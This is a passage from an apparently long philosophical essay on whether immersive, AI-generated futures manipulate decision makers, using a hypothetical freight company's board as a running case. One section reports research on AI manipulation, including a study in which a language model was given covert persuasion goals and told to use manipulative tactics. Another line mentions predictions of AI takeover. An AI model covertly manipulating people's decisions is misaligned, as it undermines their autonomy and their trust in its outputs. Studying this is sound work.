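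The group's forecasts at first moved later after publication. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but that their median estimates had been somewhat later. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took the shift as vindication. He had already called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science", and he now complained that Washington had built its entire national policy on a fantasy. He cites an angry White House adviser and some familiar talking points, but does not identify any decision that the scenario changed.

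In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable targets was about 65 per cent as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. They later raised the estimate to about 75 per cent. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The biggest change came on 10 November. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect that in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, a company will probably be better off with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers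 and no AI. They also admit that their model failed, since three months earlier even its most aggressive version had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4 per cent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected reactions ranging from warnings of an AI takeover within a year to plenty of scepticism.

The forecasts moved later and then earlier because of measurements, while the story stayed as gripping as it had been in April 2025. A reader who judged the forecasts by the force of the writing would have missed both changes. This counts equally against believing *AI 2027* because it was absorbing and dismissing it because it read like a thriller. Marcus also had a better argument, that events were very unlikely to unfold exactly as described. But this is true of every detailed scenario, and it hardly bears on whether superhuman AI will arrive around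 the time *AI 2027* describes.

### Dry reports and real threats

A defender of immersive futures can fairly object that official reports can also mislead people. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, calculated that an aircraft spreading 100 kilograms of anthrax could kill between one and three million people. The figure assumed highly efficient delivery on a clear, calm night, and the report was almost entirely about attacks by states. Four years later a terrorism analyst cited it to support a warning about a "new age of terrorism". Sceptics can answer that the report stated its assumptions, so any reader could check them, whereas a novelist hides them in the plot. That advantage only helps people who read past the headline number.

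Ignoring a vivid threat can also be a mistake. Clarke later recalled that in the early 1990s the idea of terrorism inside the United States was "completely foreign to us". Some people laughed at Clinton's fear of germs until the anthrax letters killed five Americans in 2001. The stockpile was still in use during COVID-19, when TIME reported that 500 million respirator masks had been ordered for it. These events don't make Preston's virus more realistic, but a government that had rejected the stockpile because the idea resembled a thriller would also have been reasoning badly.

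A small risk can justify a large expense. If there were a 2 per cent chance of a strike that would cost the freight company €1 billion, it would be worth paying up to about €20 million to remove the risk. But the board needs a source for the 2 per cent estimate, and a film can't provide one. In 1997 Congress's own auditors complained that agencies had not based their counter-terrorism budgets on a sound assessment of the threat. Clinton avoided that problem when he answered his critics. He told his interviewers that he would be delighted if, in 20 years, people called him a kook because nothing had happened, and that his efforts would deserve much of the credit for the lack of attacks. By that standard, neither an attack nor the absence of one could show that he had spent too much.

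### How sceptics would judge the four versions

Sceptics could accept version A if the directors took their probabilities from the sources rather than the bulletins, and the week's delay gives them time for this. Showing three futures does not guarantee balance, because one bulletin may be better made than the others. If a director's estimate of the chance of a strike rises during the week, she should be able to name the fact that changed her mind.

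Version B fails despite its honest labels because the directors vote with one story fresh in their minds, no competing story to compare it with, and no time to look up how often such things happen.

In version C the team forges a rival's leaked plan. A genuine leak would be good evidence, and acting on it would be sensible, so the directors don't make the mistake that sceptics warn about. The forgery would be just as wrong if the document were dull.

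Version D is the worst of the three labelled versions. The team chose the material for its effect on the chair, so the strength of the chair's reaction reflects the chair's fears rather than the size of the risk. People who defend the use of emotion in decisions might accept the bulletin if automated ports would in fact provoke a strike. Sceptics would still object, because the chair would be equally alarmed whether the chance of a strike was 2 per cent or 60, and a table of past port strikes would be a better basis for estimating that chance.

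## The view that manipulation begins with concealment

The forged plan in version C would be wrong even if it led the directors to a good decision. Arguments over whether feeling helps or harms judgement don't explain why. The obvious explanation is that the strategy team hid what it was doing, and some philosophers have based a general account of manipulation on this kind of concealment. On their account, an immersive future isn't manipulative, however moving it is, if the audience can see what it is, who made it and what its makers want.

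### Manipulation as hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give the most explicit version of this view in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, which discusses targeted advertising and Cambridge Analytica, a firm that critics accused of profiling voters to play on their "inner demons". They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if its targets aren't conscious of it and couldn't easily become conscious of it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Most ordinary film-making doesn't meet the second condition, so it doesn't count as manipulation. Few viewers notice the music under a news bulletin, for example, but any of them could identify it if they wondered why the bulletin had upset them.

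A persuader offers reasons and a coercer takes away options, and the target usually knows which is happening. Targets of manipulation find out afterwards, if at all, and then feel "played". Lying is one way to manipulate, as when someone who wants their partner to clean the house falsely says that the partner's mother is about to visit. But the influence can be hidden even when every statement is true. Susser and colleagues give the example of a psychiatrist who shows adverts only to people who probably have depression, at the times of day when they probably feel worst.

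They argue that manipulation is wrong because it damages autonomy, the capacity to make one's own decisions for reasons one accepts. Hidden influence can steer people towards goals they haven't chosen and can make them act on reasons that aren't really theirs. Because the harm is to the process of deciding, it remains even when the manipulator means well and the target ends up better off. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the pictures for his own walls even if an art expert would choose better ones. They allow that a large enough benefit could justify the harm, for instance if manipulating someone were the only way to save that person's life. A strategy team that believes automated ports will save the company might appeal to this exception, but it would have to explain why it couldn't just tell the board what it believes.

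Concealment is arguably worse here than in the case of Scanlon's walls, which are his own business, because directors vote on behalf of shareholders and staff. If a team has secretly steered the vote, people with no authority over the €400 million have in effect decided how to spend it, and the directors will defend the decision with reasons that didn't lead them to it.

That argument also holds despite an objection that Klenk and Hancock make to Susser and colleagues in *Autonomy and online manipulation*. They argue that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers need evidence that a manipulative technology reduces autonomy and can't infer this from the definition of manipulation. Even if the directors remained fully autonomous, shareholders would still have a complaint about who had really made the decision.

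### What a team can hide

In version C the team hides that the document is invented. A team could admit that and still hide who was behind it. Directors would read a letter from a fictional dockworker differently if they knew that a crane manufacturer had paid for it. A team can also hide its aim, by presenting a session as open-ended exploration when it has already decided that it wants a yes. It can hide its technique too, as in version D, where the chair doesn't know that somebody built the bulletin around her fears.

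Admitting one of these things doesn't excuse hiding another. Susser and colleagues argue that telling people they are being manipulated isn't enough to neutralise the manipulation, because they also need to know who is doing it, by what strategy and why. They doubt that online notices can do this, because short ones leave out what matters and full ones overwhelm the reader. That worry is much weaker in a boardroom, where a dozen directors with an hour to spare can hear the whole explanation and ask questions.

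### From obvious fiction to hoax

Designers have also argued about concealment. *Design Fiction: Does the search for plausibility lead to deception?* (Coulton, Lindley and Akmal, 2016) sorts works of design fiction into those that are obviously fictional, those their makers identify as fictional, and those whose fictional status is ambiguous or concealed.

Their example of obvious fiction is *Uninvited Guests*, a short film by Superflux. Thomas is 70 and has lived alone since his wife died. His children have sent him a smart fork, a walking stick, a pill container and various sensors to monitor his diet, health and sleep from a distance. The devices increasingly trigger messages from the family when he breaks their rules. Superflux 3D-printed all the devices in fluorescent colours and called them "ghosts of the future". Nobody is likely to mistake them for real products, and the story doesn't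 depend on anyone doing so.

Works that rely on a label are easier to mistake for fact. *A Digital Tomorrow*, by members of Near Future Laboratory, shows gestures that people might make around future devices. The rooms look ordinary and the technology sometimes fails, so a viewer who had never heard of design fiction could take parts of it as real. Lindley and Coulton's own *Game of Drones* did cause confusion. It is a research paper about a fictional trial in which retired police officers and soldiers flew drones remotely over a small British city and earned points for catching illegal parking and dog fouling. In 2015 they submitted it to an academic conference on games, with "design fiction" among the keywords and an admission in the conclusion that the trial was invented.

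The reviewers' comments indicated that they hadn't fully grasped that the trial was fictitious, and some researchers at the conference reacted the same way. Peer reviewers are supposed to read closely, so a director working through a long board pack may well make the same mistake. The digital library that holds the paper also mislabelled it, automatically tagging it as work on robotics for government organisations.

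The Audio Tooth Implant, which James Auger and Jimmy Loizeau showed at the Science Museum in London in 2002, went further. It was supposedly a tiny receiver that a dentist could fit inside a tooth, where it would pick up phone calls and pass them to the inner ear as vibrations. They exhibited a clear resin tooth with a chip in it and a promotional film from a "Mibec corporation". Nothing in the film indicated that the product was speculative.

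The two designers later told Wired how the coverage came about, in an interview that Coulton and colleagues retell. One reporter lost interest after learning that the implant was only an idea meant to start a conversation. When the next reporter called, the designers said that they were looking to build a prototype and might have it available within a year. CBS News' *Talk Of The Tooth* then reported that two inventors had unveiled a prototype. Time's *Phone Tooth* (2002), an entry in the magazine's list of the year's best inventions, gave the tooth's availability as "Prototype".

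Coulton and colleagues go too far in attributing all the international coverage to that lie. They themselves quote a BBC report that the tooth was only supposed to stimulate debate, and a museum spokeswoman described it as still conceptual in Design Week's *MIT Medialab gets its teeth into spy implant*. Other reporters could have learned the truth with one phone call. Auger and Loizeau made a similar excuse, saying that reporters had shown little scepticism and made up details of their own. The influence on reporters may therefore not have been fully hidden, since Susser and colleagues require that the target couldn't easily have found out. But Time's readers had less reason to check, because they relied on Time to have done so.

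*Audio tooth implant* (Loizeau and Auger, 2002), a university record of the work, describes the product as a "conceit" for exploring how the media take up dramatic technology. That could well have been the designers' plan all along, but according to Wired, they lied because an honest description had lost them a story. They did get the debate they wanted. Visitors queued at the museum to try a crude imitation made from a walkie-talkie and a plastic cocktail stick, and CBS News found reactions ranging from consumer interest to horror at the loss of privacy. It isn't obvious that those visitors needed the lie to form an opinion. The lie attracted attention, which a strategy team doesn't need to do because its directors are already in the room.

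Coulton and colleagues made an ambiguous work of their own, a video in the style of a crowdfunding pitch for an invented software kit that let devices measure empathy. They considered putting up a fake Kickstarter page but decided this would be deliberately deceitful. Instead they shared the video on social media with no sign that it was fiction. A documentary maker got in touch and was hard to convince that nobody was going to build the machine.

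Their distinction between the page and the videos makes some sense, because a Kickstarter page asks people for money. But on the hidden-influence account the two are alike, because the videos concealed the same fact the page would have. The researchers seem to have drawn the line based on how bad a lie would feel to tell, even though the documentary maker's mistake would have been much the same either way.

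### Artifacts that strangers come across

Some futurists conceal things because they value surprise. FoAM's *Guerilla Futures* describes the practice as experiments in the street with an "unsuspecting public", and lists people's spontaneous reactions among the benefits. Stuart Candy and Jake Dunagan staged a series of such experiments in October 2007, including the signs announcing a Starbucks in Honolulu's Chinatown.

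For the next instalment, they displayed a large framed drawing of a "Statue of Harmony" at several places in and near Chinatown for three days (Candy, 2007, *green dragon*). Souvenirs of the statue appeared in tourist shops. The statue came from a scenario set in 2026, in which China is the predominant superpower. Another instalment was set during an imagined flu epidemic in 2016, with the National Guard sealing off the neighbourhood (Candy, 2007, *bird cage*). It included an installation called "Missing".

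The pair did own up, more than two weeks after the first installation. A panel dated 22 October, which Candy (2007) reproduces, explained the project to visitors at an art exhibition, named both men and invited people to a workshop in November. Someone who had worried about the Starbucks but never went to the exhibition might not have found out.

The definition of manipulation covers only influence on decisions, and most of the passers-by weren't deciding anything. Their complaint would be that someone had fooled and perhaps upset them. Another project that year came closer to manipulation. According to Libarynth's *Guerrilla Futures*, the FoundFutures project mailed cards from four different versions of Hawaii in about 2030 to the homes of more than 100 community leaders. It worked this way, according to the same notes, because official processes had been too timid: "If you can't do it officially,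 do it unofficially". On this account, whether the mailing was manipulation depends on whether the leaders could tell who was writing to them and why.

### Why familiar formats deceive

Coulton and colleagues conclude that whether people mistake a design fiction for reality depends mainly on how familiar its format is. If it looks like a research paper and sits in a library of research papers, readers will treat it as one, even when it is labelled as fiction. They compare this to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which borrowed the form of news bulletins. Historians dispute how many listeners believed it, but some did, despite announcements at the start, before and after the middle break, and at the end.

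The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited to a handful of works, some of them the researchers' own. Nobody showed the same story to two audiences, in a familiar form to one and an unfamiliar form to the other. The signposts in *Game of Drones*, a keyword and a late confession, were also easy to miss in any format, so a large warning on the first page might have prevented the confusion.

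If format matters this much, generative AI makes the problem worse, especially for decision makers. Directors and ministers read a narrow range of documents, such as board papers, analysts' notes, briefings and minutes. They trust these partly because outsiders used to find the house style and jargon hard to imitate. A language model can learn both from a few examples, and the company's files are full of them. So even if a document looks exactly like the finance department's work, that is no longer much evidence that the department wrote it.

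People can at least tell from the bulletin's 2032 date that it is invented. They get no such clue from an invented analyst's note dated last Tuesday, a recorded interview with a present-day dockworker or a rival's leaked plan. A team that wants to avoid deceiving anyone could copy Superflux and make its artifacts visibly strange, which is as easy with AI as making them realistic. But a strange-looking board paper would lose some of the persuasive power that made the team want to use one.

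A fictional scenario can also lose its label. In 2018 The Verge uncovered an internal Google video, *The Selfish Ledger*, about using people's data to guide their behaviour, possibly towards goals that reflected Google's own values. How We Get To Next's *Why Designers Are Making Real Versions of Imaginary Objects* reports Google's explanation that the video was a design fiction, meant to disturb, and never a plan for real products. That may well be true, but outsiders who saw the video without its context had only Google's word for it. A director who forwards the port bulletin without the slide that explains it would put colleagues in a similar position. A company caught with a real plan could also claim that it was fiction.

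### Influence in plain sight

The hidden-influence account struggles to explain manipulation that nobody hides. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, collects cases from other philosophers and adds some of his own. In one, Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is dangerous and tells her all weekend that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes. She feels guilty and cancels. In another, an employee is competing for a promotion with a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic. The employee openly drinks in front of the colleague and is open about hoping for a relapse that will decide who gets promoted. Klenk regards both as manipulation, though nothing is hidden.

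Susser and colleagues suspect that people who seem to manipulate openly have usually tried to hide it and failed. That doesn't fit Janice's father, who repeats himself all weekend and thinks she ought to feel guilty. Their better reply is that once people know about an influence, they can weigh it like any other consideration. Janice may reasonably decide that her parents' fear is a good reason to stay at home, and she would then have made up her own mind, though under some pressure.

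The reply is less convincing for Zaire, an online marketing expert in another of Klenk's cases. As her 30th birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She understands why they are appearing and does her best to ignore them, but she starts to doubt her decision not to have children. Knowing about the influence hasn't allowed her to discount it. Similarly, a director could know that the team chose a bulletin's music to frighten her and still be frightened. Because Zaire is invented, experiments on labels are needed to establish how often knowledge fails to protect people.

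Flattery raises a different problem for the hidden-influence account. Suppose a car salesman asks a buyer to imagine what colleagues would think if they saw him in that car. Klenk argues that if the buyer sees through this, the account implies that no manipulation took place. Whether the salesman manipulates would then depend on how alert the buyer is, and buyers who fell for it would seem partly to blame. Governments might also conclude that they should educate buyers and leave salesmen alone.

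This objection is weaker than it looks, because Susser and colleagues distinguish trying to manipulate from succeeding. A salesman whose flattery fails has still tried to manipulate. But the distinction doesn't help when nobody tries to disguise the flattery. Suppose the strategy team tells the chair in front of the whole board that only a leader of her courage could approve the ports. Everyone, including the chair, recognises this as flattery, but she may still want to live up to it.

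One of Susser and colleagues' own examples fits their definition poorly. They list countdown clocks on shopping sites among the tactics that hurry or undermine deliberation, but a countdown clock works by being visible. The deadline might be fake, and some shoppers won't realise that the clock is meant to stop them from thinking, yet many know this and hurry anyway. If using the clock on those shoppers is still objectionable, the reason must be something other than concealment. Klenk instead proposes that manipulators are careless about whether their methods reveal good reasons to the target.

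### What this account says about the freight company

Version C is the clearest case of manipulation. The team hides that the plan is invented, who wrote it and why, and the directors have no easy way to find out. It would still be manipulation if the ports were an excellent investment or the rival turned out to have a similar plan.

Version D fails too, despite its honest label. The chair knows that the bulletin is fictional and that AI made it, but not that the team designed it around her fears. She will probably assume that any other chair would have seen the same bulletin. The label may even strengthen that assumption, because someone who has just read a disclosure is likely to think nothing else needs disclosing. The team could fix this by telling her how it chose the material. A critic who would still object to the bulletin after that must think something besides concealment is wrong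 with it.

On this view, Version A doesn't manipulate the directors about anything the team has disclosed. Its labels tell them that the content is invented and that AI was used, and they can inspect the sources. The labels don't disclose the team's aim, so if the team wants the ports built, it should say so before it shows the bulletins.

Version B mostly passes as well, which many people will find too lenient. If the team made three bulletins and quietly dropped two, it has hidden something important. If it made only one and says so, its openness helps, because the directors know they are seeing only one future and voting straight afterwards, and any of them can ask for a postponement. But if nobody asks, they will vote without knowing what other futures would have shown.

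## The view that manipulation depends on the persuader's aims and methods

Janice's father made her feel guilty openly, and many people would still say that he manipulated her. Robert Noggle, Cass Sunstein and Michael Klenk have each proposed a definition under which manipulation can be open. Noggle focuses on the state of mind the persuader is trying to produce, Sunstein on whether the target gets a fair chance to think, and Klenk on why the persuader chose the method.

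### What an open manipulator does wrong

The philosopher Noggle starts from the idea that beliefs, desires and emotions can each fall short of an ideal. A belief does so if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. In a 1996 paper, which he quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), he defined manipulation as the attempt to make someone fall short of such ideals. Iago, for example, deliberately leads Othello to hold false beliefs and to feel suspicion and jealousy that nothing in Othello's marriage justifies.

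The definition suits immersive futures because it doesn't class every appeal to emotion as manipulation. A graphic film about smoking may tell smokers nothing new, but it needn't manipulate them, because fear is a reasonable response to lung cancer. A bulletin that left the freight company's directors terrified of a two-day strike would be different, because a strike that short doesn't warrant terror.

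In 1996 Noggle judged manipulation by the manipulator's own ideals, so a strategy team that is sincerely panicking about strikes can't manipulate the board by spreading its panic. Other philosophers hold that the state of mind has to be faulty in fact. On that view, the panicking team does manipulate the board, even though it doesn't mean to mislead anyone. Enthusiasts probably make a good share of immersive futures, so the two views will disagree about many real cases.

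The main counterexample is nagging. A teenager who begs for a phone every evening does not give her parents a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. They just want her to stop. In his 2025 revision, the Mistake Account, Noggle says that nagging works when people give in against their better judgement, which is also a mistake. That covers some parents, but others may sensibly judge that buying the phone is worth it to end the begging.

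In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the Harvard legal scholar Sunstein (2015) calls an influence manipulative "to the extent that" it fails to engage or appeal sufficiently to people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He opens with a pitch from the television series *Mad Men*, in which the advertising man Don Draper shows Kodak's managers slides of his own once-happy family and tells them that their new projector is a time machine. Draper hasn't lied about the projector, and the managers know he wants their business, but they cancel their meetings with other companies and so never compare his pitch with another. Sunstein considers this sort of manipulation fairly benign, though it would be less so if the managers were about to spend €400 million.

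This definition depends mostly on the word "sufficiently", which Sunstein deliberately leaves open. He lists a vivid presentation about a mortgage as a borderline case. The definition also seems to cover too much, since a candidate who dresses well for a job interview gives the panel very little to deliberate about. In a footnote, Sunstein raises the possibility that it covers too little. Some judgements are properly automatic, such as an immediate attraction to a person, and a friend who used vivid pictures to spoil that attraction might be manipulating someone who had no need to deliberate. In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Sunstein doubts that any single definition will cover every case.

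On Klenk's account, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the chosen method reveals any reasons that person may have for doing so. He suggests asking whether the persuader would have used the same method if it had revealed no reasons at all. The meditation app Headspace, for example, sends its users reminders to be mindful. The company isn't manipulating users if it chose reminders because they show why meditating is worthwhile, but it is if it would have sent the same reminders to keep people in the app even if they didn't show this. The test also explains why openly flattering the chair about her courage is a problem, since her courage is no reason to automate a port and the team doesn't care that it isn't.

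Klenk concedes that his definition covers a lot of ordinary life, including most selling and much of what parents say to small children. He replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. This is consistent, but directors on a board also want to know when to object, and they can't decide that from the definition alone.

Some influence is unavoidable, but that doesn't justify every kind of influence. Makers of immersive futures sometimes say that they can't avoid influencing people, since every bulletin has to open with something and every letter has to come from somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this kind of argument with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door as it closes.

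### When a model picks the most moving version

Suppose the freight company's team has a language model write 40 versions of the dockworker's letter, tests them on a panel of employees and gives the board the one that upset the panel most. Nobody set out to exploit the directors, and the model may have no intentions.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) characterise manipulation by four factors: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether people are unaware of the influence, and whether it harms them. A system has an incentive if influencing people would earn it more reward in training, as when making users angry keeps them on a social media site. It intends a behaviour, by their definition, if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective, which doesn't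 require consciousness.

Carroll and colleagues point out that nobody agrees on how to measure intent in a machine. But a definition of manipulation that leaves out intent would also condemn a system that did something manipulative once, by accident, while trying out its options. That problem largely disappears in the case of the letter. Each of the 40 versions may be an accident, but the team's rule for choosing among them is not, and it would pick the most upsetting letter every time. Carroll and colleagues also insist that attributing intent to a system doesn't absolve its designers.

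*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) drops the requirement of intention and defines manipulative outputs instead. Under this definition, an output is manipulative if it is likely to change what people believe, want or do, works by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade people's decision-making. Daniel Susser co-wrote the paper, although his own earlier definition of manipulation as hidden influence requires intention.

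The paper accepts that good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account. This matters because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, an earlier definition for AI systems was so broad that it might have counted any story that plays on emotions as manipulation. But a letter from one sympathetic person nearly always exploits some bias, so whether it is manipulative depends almost entirely on whether it is likely to degrade the directors' judgement. That is about as hard to settle as what counts as "sufficiently" in Sunstein's definition.

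Seliem El-Sayed and Canfer Akbulut, who co-wrote the paper, have since worked on measuring manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports studies on public policy, finance or health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and a control group read information cards that were also one-sided. The researchers always gave the model a covert goal. In one condition they told it to use particular manipulative tactics, and in another they did not and told it not to deceive anyone. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds.

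So the most moving of the freight company's 40 letters isn't necessarily the most manipulative. It might have moved the panel by explaining most clearly what a dockworker stands to lose, or by exaggerating. The team can't tell which from the panel's reactions, so somebody has to read the letter and check it.

The three definitions give different answers here. Under Noggle's 1996 version, the team probably hasn't manipulated anyone, since it never tried to give the directors an unsuitable emotion. Under the version that asks whether the emotion is actually faulty, the answer depends on the letter. Sunstein would look at what happens after the directors read it, particularly how long they have to think. Klenk's definition gives the firmest answer. The team was careless because it chose the letter for its effect and never asked what it revealed, even if the letter happened to be honest.

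That seems right to me as a judgement of the team, though it says little about the letter.

 

The model's lack of intentions hardly matters in this case, because people design it and use it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several possible substitutes for the model's intention: the intentions of the system's designers, the product itself, the user, or foreseeable effects, as in negligence. Here the user is the strategy team, which could easily foresee that a contest for the most upsetting letter might reward exaggeration.

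Klenk also suggested in 2021 that machines may be unable to influence people in any other way, since most AI systems couldn't grasp causes, let alone reasons. This argument is weaker now, because the team could tell a current model to prefer the letter that best explains the effects of automation, and then check its choice against the research. Philosophers can argue about whether the model would be aiming to reveal reasons, but its choice of letter would at least depend on those reasons.

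### Who writes the future and who is missing

These definitions all concern the people who watch an immersive future. A more political criticism is about who wrote the future, who is missing from it and whether opponents can answer it.

Coulton and Lindley (2017), in *Vapourworlds and Design Fiction*, apply something like this view to corporate vision films. "Vapourware" is software or hardware that a company announces but never produces, and they call an imagined world built around such products a "vapourworld". Their oldest example is Futurama, a ride that General Motors commissioned for the 1939 World's Fair in New York, which carried up to 30,000 visitors a day over a huge model of a future America full of fast roads. A newer one is *A Day Made of Glass*, a video by the glass manufacturer Corning in which a family uses one interactive surface after another. People have watched it more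 than 25 million times.

Coulton and Lindley argue that the intention behind an imagined world shapes what is in it. A company that wants to sell cars or glass presents a single desirable future as what will happen, whereas designers use design fiction to explore "what if?" questions. Nothing in such a vapourworld is old, and its screens, roads and people all seem to date from the same moment, so viewers see no breakdowns, data breaches, elderly users or machines that won't work with one another.

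The authors make design fiction themselves, and the contrast favors their own field, but academics have careers to advance just as companies have products to sell. Their observations are more useful than their account of motives, because anyone can see whether a film shows one future or several, and whether anything in it is old or broken, without knowing its makers' reasons. Manipulation also has little to do with concealment. Visitors to Futurama could see that a car company wanted more roads, but the ride didn't show them what a country with fewer cars might have been like.

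### A film for one viewer

On 12 June 2018, towards the end of their meeting in Singapore, President Donald Trump showed Kim Jong Un, the leader of North Korea, a four-minute film on an iPad. The US National Security Council had made it in the style of a cinema trailer, with a credit to "Destiny Pictures". According to Bloomberg's *Here's the Mini-Movie Trump's Team Made for Kim*, the film presented two futures, "moving back", with images of war and ruin, and "moving forward", with a missile launch in reverse, the dark country lighting up at night and skyscrapers going up. The narrator said that only a very few people ever renew their homeland and change history, and asked what Kim would choose.

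The makers seem to have tailored the video to Kim. The Intercept (2018), in an openly hostile article, points to a basketball player dunking (Kim reportedly likes the sport), a shot of Sylvester Stallone, and the flag of Switzerland, where Kim went to school. The basketball shot is convincing evidence of tailoring, but the Stallone link is weaker because it rests on a concert in Pyongyang where Kim heard the theme from *Rocky*.

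Almost nothing about the film was covert. Kim knew who was showing it to him and what they wanted, and he could hardly have believed the studio was real. The council said that its purpose was to demonstrate the benefits of complete denuclearisation. The skyscrapers do point to one, since disarming might well have brought investment, so those images could pass Klenk's test. The basketball and the talk of great men fail it, because they gave Kim no reason to disarm and the council would presumably have dropped them if they hadn't appealed to him.

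The choice of two futures matters under Noggle's definition because, if Kim had other options, the film encouraged a false belief. He took another option that same day, when he signed a promise "to work toward" denuclearisation, which The Intercept compares to one his grandfather had made 25 years earlier. The images of war are harder to classify. Kim had good reason to be afraid, since they came from a government that could start a war, but that makes them closer to a threat than to a trick.

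The political criticism is weaker against the part of the film aimed at Kim. He had his aides with him and the backing of a state, and he could answer however he liked. Other North Koreans had no say, though they would have to live in whichever future he chose. Nobody outside the room knows whether the film affected him. Trump said "I think he loved it", but Bloomberg reported Kim's reaction as unknown.

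### "New Gaza" at Davos

Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, presented a "master plan" for rebuilding Gaza at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. His slides showed gleaming towers along the coast, and he said the plan would need at least $25 billion in investment (Hairsine, 2026, *Kushner presents 'master plan' for rebuilding postwar Gaza*). Hairsine doesn't report that AI made the images, and the objections to them would also apply to an architect's drawings.

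NPR's *What Jared Kushner's 'New Gaza' plan includes, and what it leaves out* (2026) reported that the plan doesn't cover the transfer of land deeds, how Palestinians would get the new housing, or how families would leave the buildings it would demolish, many of which are still intact. The plan replaces the northern towns of Beit Lahia and Jabalia with farmland, data centres and factories. Rami Abdel-Aal, whose home in Rafah is gone, asked, "did you ask a single person in Gaza to do this?" NPR could not establish whether anyone had consulted Palestinians, though Kushner credited an Israeli property investor, Yakir Gabay, with a key role.

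Some of this is unavoidable in a short presentation, and a spokesperson told NPR that the figures for the first phase were "just the start". NPR's suggestion that the plan implies a smaller population is also uncertain, because towers can house more people on less land. But the slides closely fit Coulton and Lindley's description. They show one future with nothing old in it, leaving out places where people live or lived until recently. Kushner told the audience that "stuff like this is very doable if we make it happen".

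An investor who saw the slides and thought only about returns might not have been wrong about those returns. If investors had learned of every omission and paid anyway, nobody would have manipulated them, but Abdel-Aal's complaint would be just as strong. He objects to having no say in the plan, which is an injustice to him rather than a fault in how investors decided. Excluding people can also impair investors' decisions when those people know something investors need. Unsettled land claims, which residents would have raised at once, wrong the owners and also put $25 billion at risk.

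Generative AI makes it cheap for residents or a dockworkers' union to produce a rival vision of the future, but it doesn't get them onto the stage at Davos or into the boardroom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people without power often resort to manipulation because they can't use open methods. That may be a reason to blame the union less for an exaggerated film, but the film would misinform the directors just as much.

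### Can anyone check a persuader's aims?

A practical objection is that nobody can directly observe a persuader's aims. The team will say that it wanted to inform the board, and it may believe this. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. Joan makes them feel guilty and seems to be trying to, though she never consciously intends it. If Joan can't report her own aims correctly, a questionnaire is unlikely to reveal a strategy team's aims reliably.

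But outsiders can inspect what the team did, including which futures it dropped, what it changed for particular viewers and who set the time of the vote. Working with AI can make this easier, because instructions that a manager would once have given a film-maker in conversation now exist in writing. Fazer's planners, for example, asked their model both for more captivating scenarios and for reasons to doubt them. The first request alone would look careless, but together they suggest that the planners cared about more than captivating their audience.

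The most telling record would be of the team choosing accuracy over impact. If it rejected its most gripping bulletin because the bulletin overstated the risk of a strike, it has passed something close to Klenk's test. A team that can't name one occasion when it made such a choice probably never looked for one. Records have limits, since people can still agree on their real purpose in unrecorded conversations. Carroll and colleagues also cite a warning that companies may generate so many personalised versions of their targeted marketing that they can't recover them all afterwards. A team that makes a different film for each director would need to keep every one.

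### The strategy team's choices

Version A does well on all three definitions if the team chose its bulletins for what they explain. The directors have three futures to compare, sources to check them against and a week to think. But the labels and the number of futures don't guarantee this. If the port is automated and every dockworker finds a new job in all three, the board has in effect seen only one future. Critics with political concerns would want dockworkers to help write the letter and the union to have a chance to reply during the week.

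Version B fails this test, although it mostly passed when the only test was concealment. Like Kodak's managers, the directors get one vivid pitch and no second meeting. The political scientist William Riker called winning by arranging the situation instead of changing minds "heresthetic", and holding the vote at once is an example. A team that had time to research only one future could still have asked for a later vote.

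Version C is manipulation on every account. The team intends to give the directors a false belief, and the supposedly leaked plan is invented, so it can't reveal a reason to do anything. The rival can't correct the record because it doesn't know that the document exists.

The three philosophers would judge Version D differently. Klenk would condemn it if the team chose to use the chair's fears because they were strong, even if it told her so beforehand. Sunstein would ask whether she still had a fair chance to weigh the decision, which is doubtful if the bulletin works as the team hopes. By Noggle's definition, the team hasn't manipulated her if it believes that a strike is likely and that her alarm is in proportion to it. The best evidence of what the team believed would be its estimate of the chance of a strike, written down before it made the bulletin.

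## Does absorption in a story weaken scrutiny?

Whether the chair in version D had a fair chance to weigh the decision depends partly on how well people can criticise a story while it absorbs them. Psychologists have run experiments on absorbing stories for more than 25 years. They have found good evidence that people who are more absorbed in a story are also more persuaded by it, weaker evidence that absorption reduces objections, and very little evidence on whether it damages reasoning. The first two findings don't prove that stories switch off critical thinking. A director who changes her mind after a film and raises no objections may have stopped thinking, but the film's message may also have been correct.

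### How psychologists measure absorption

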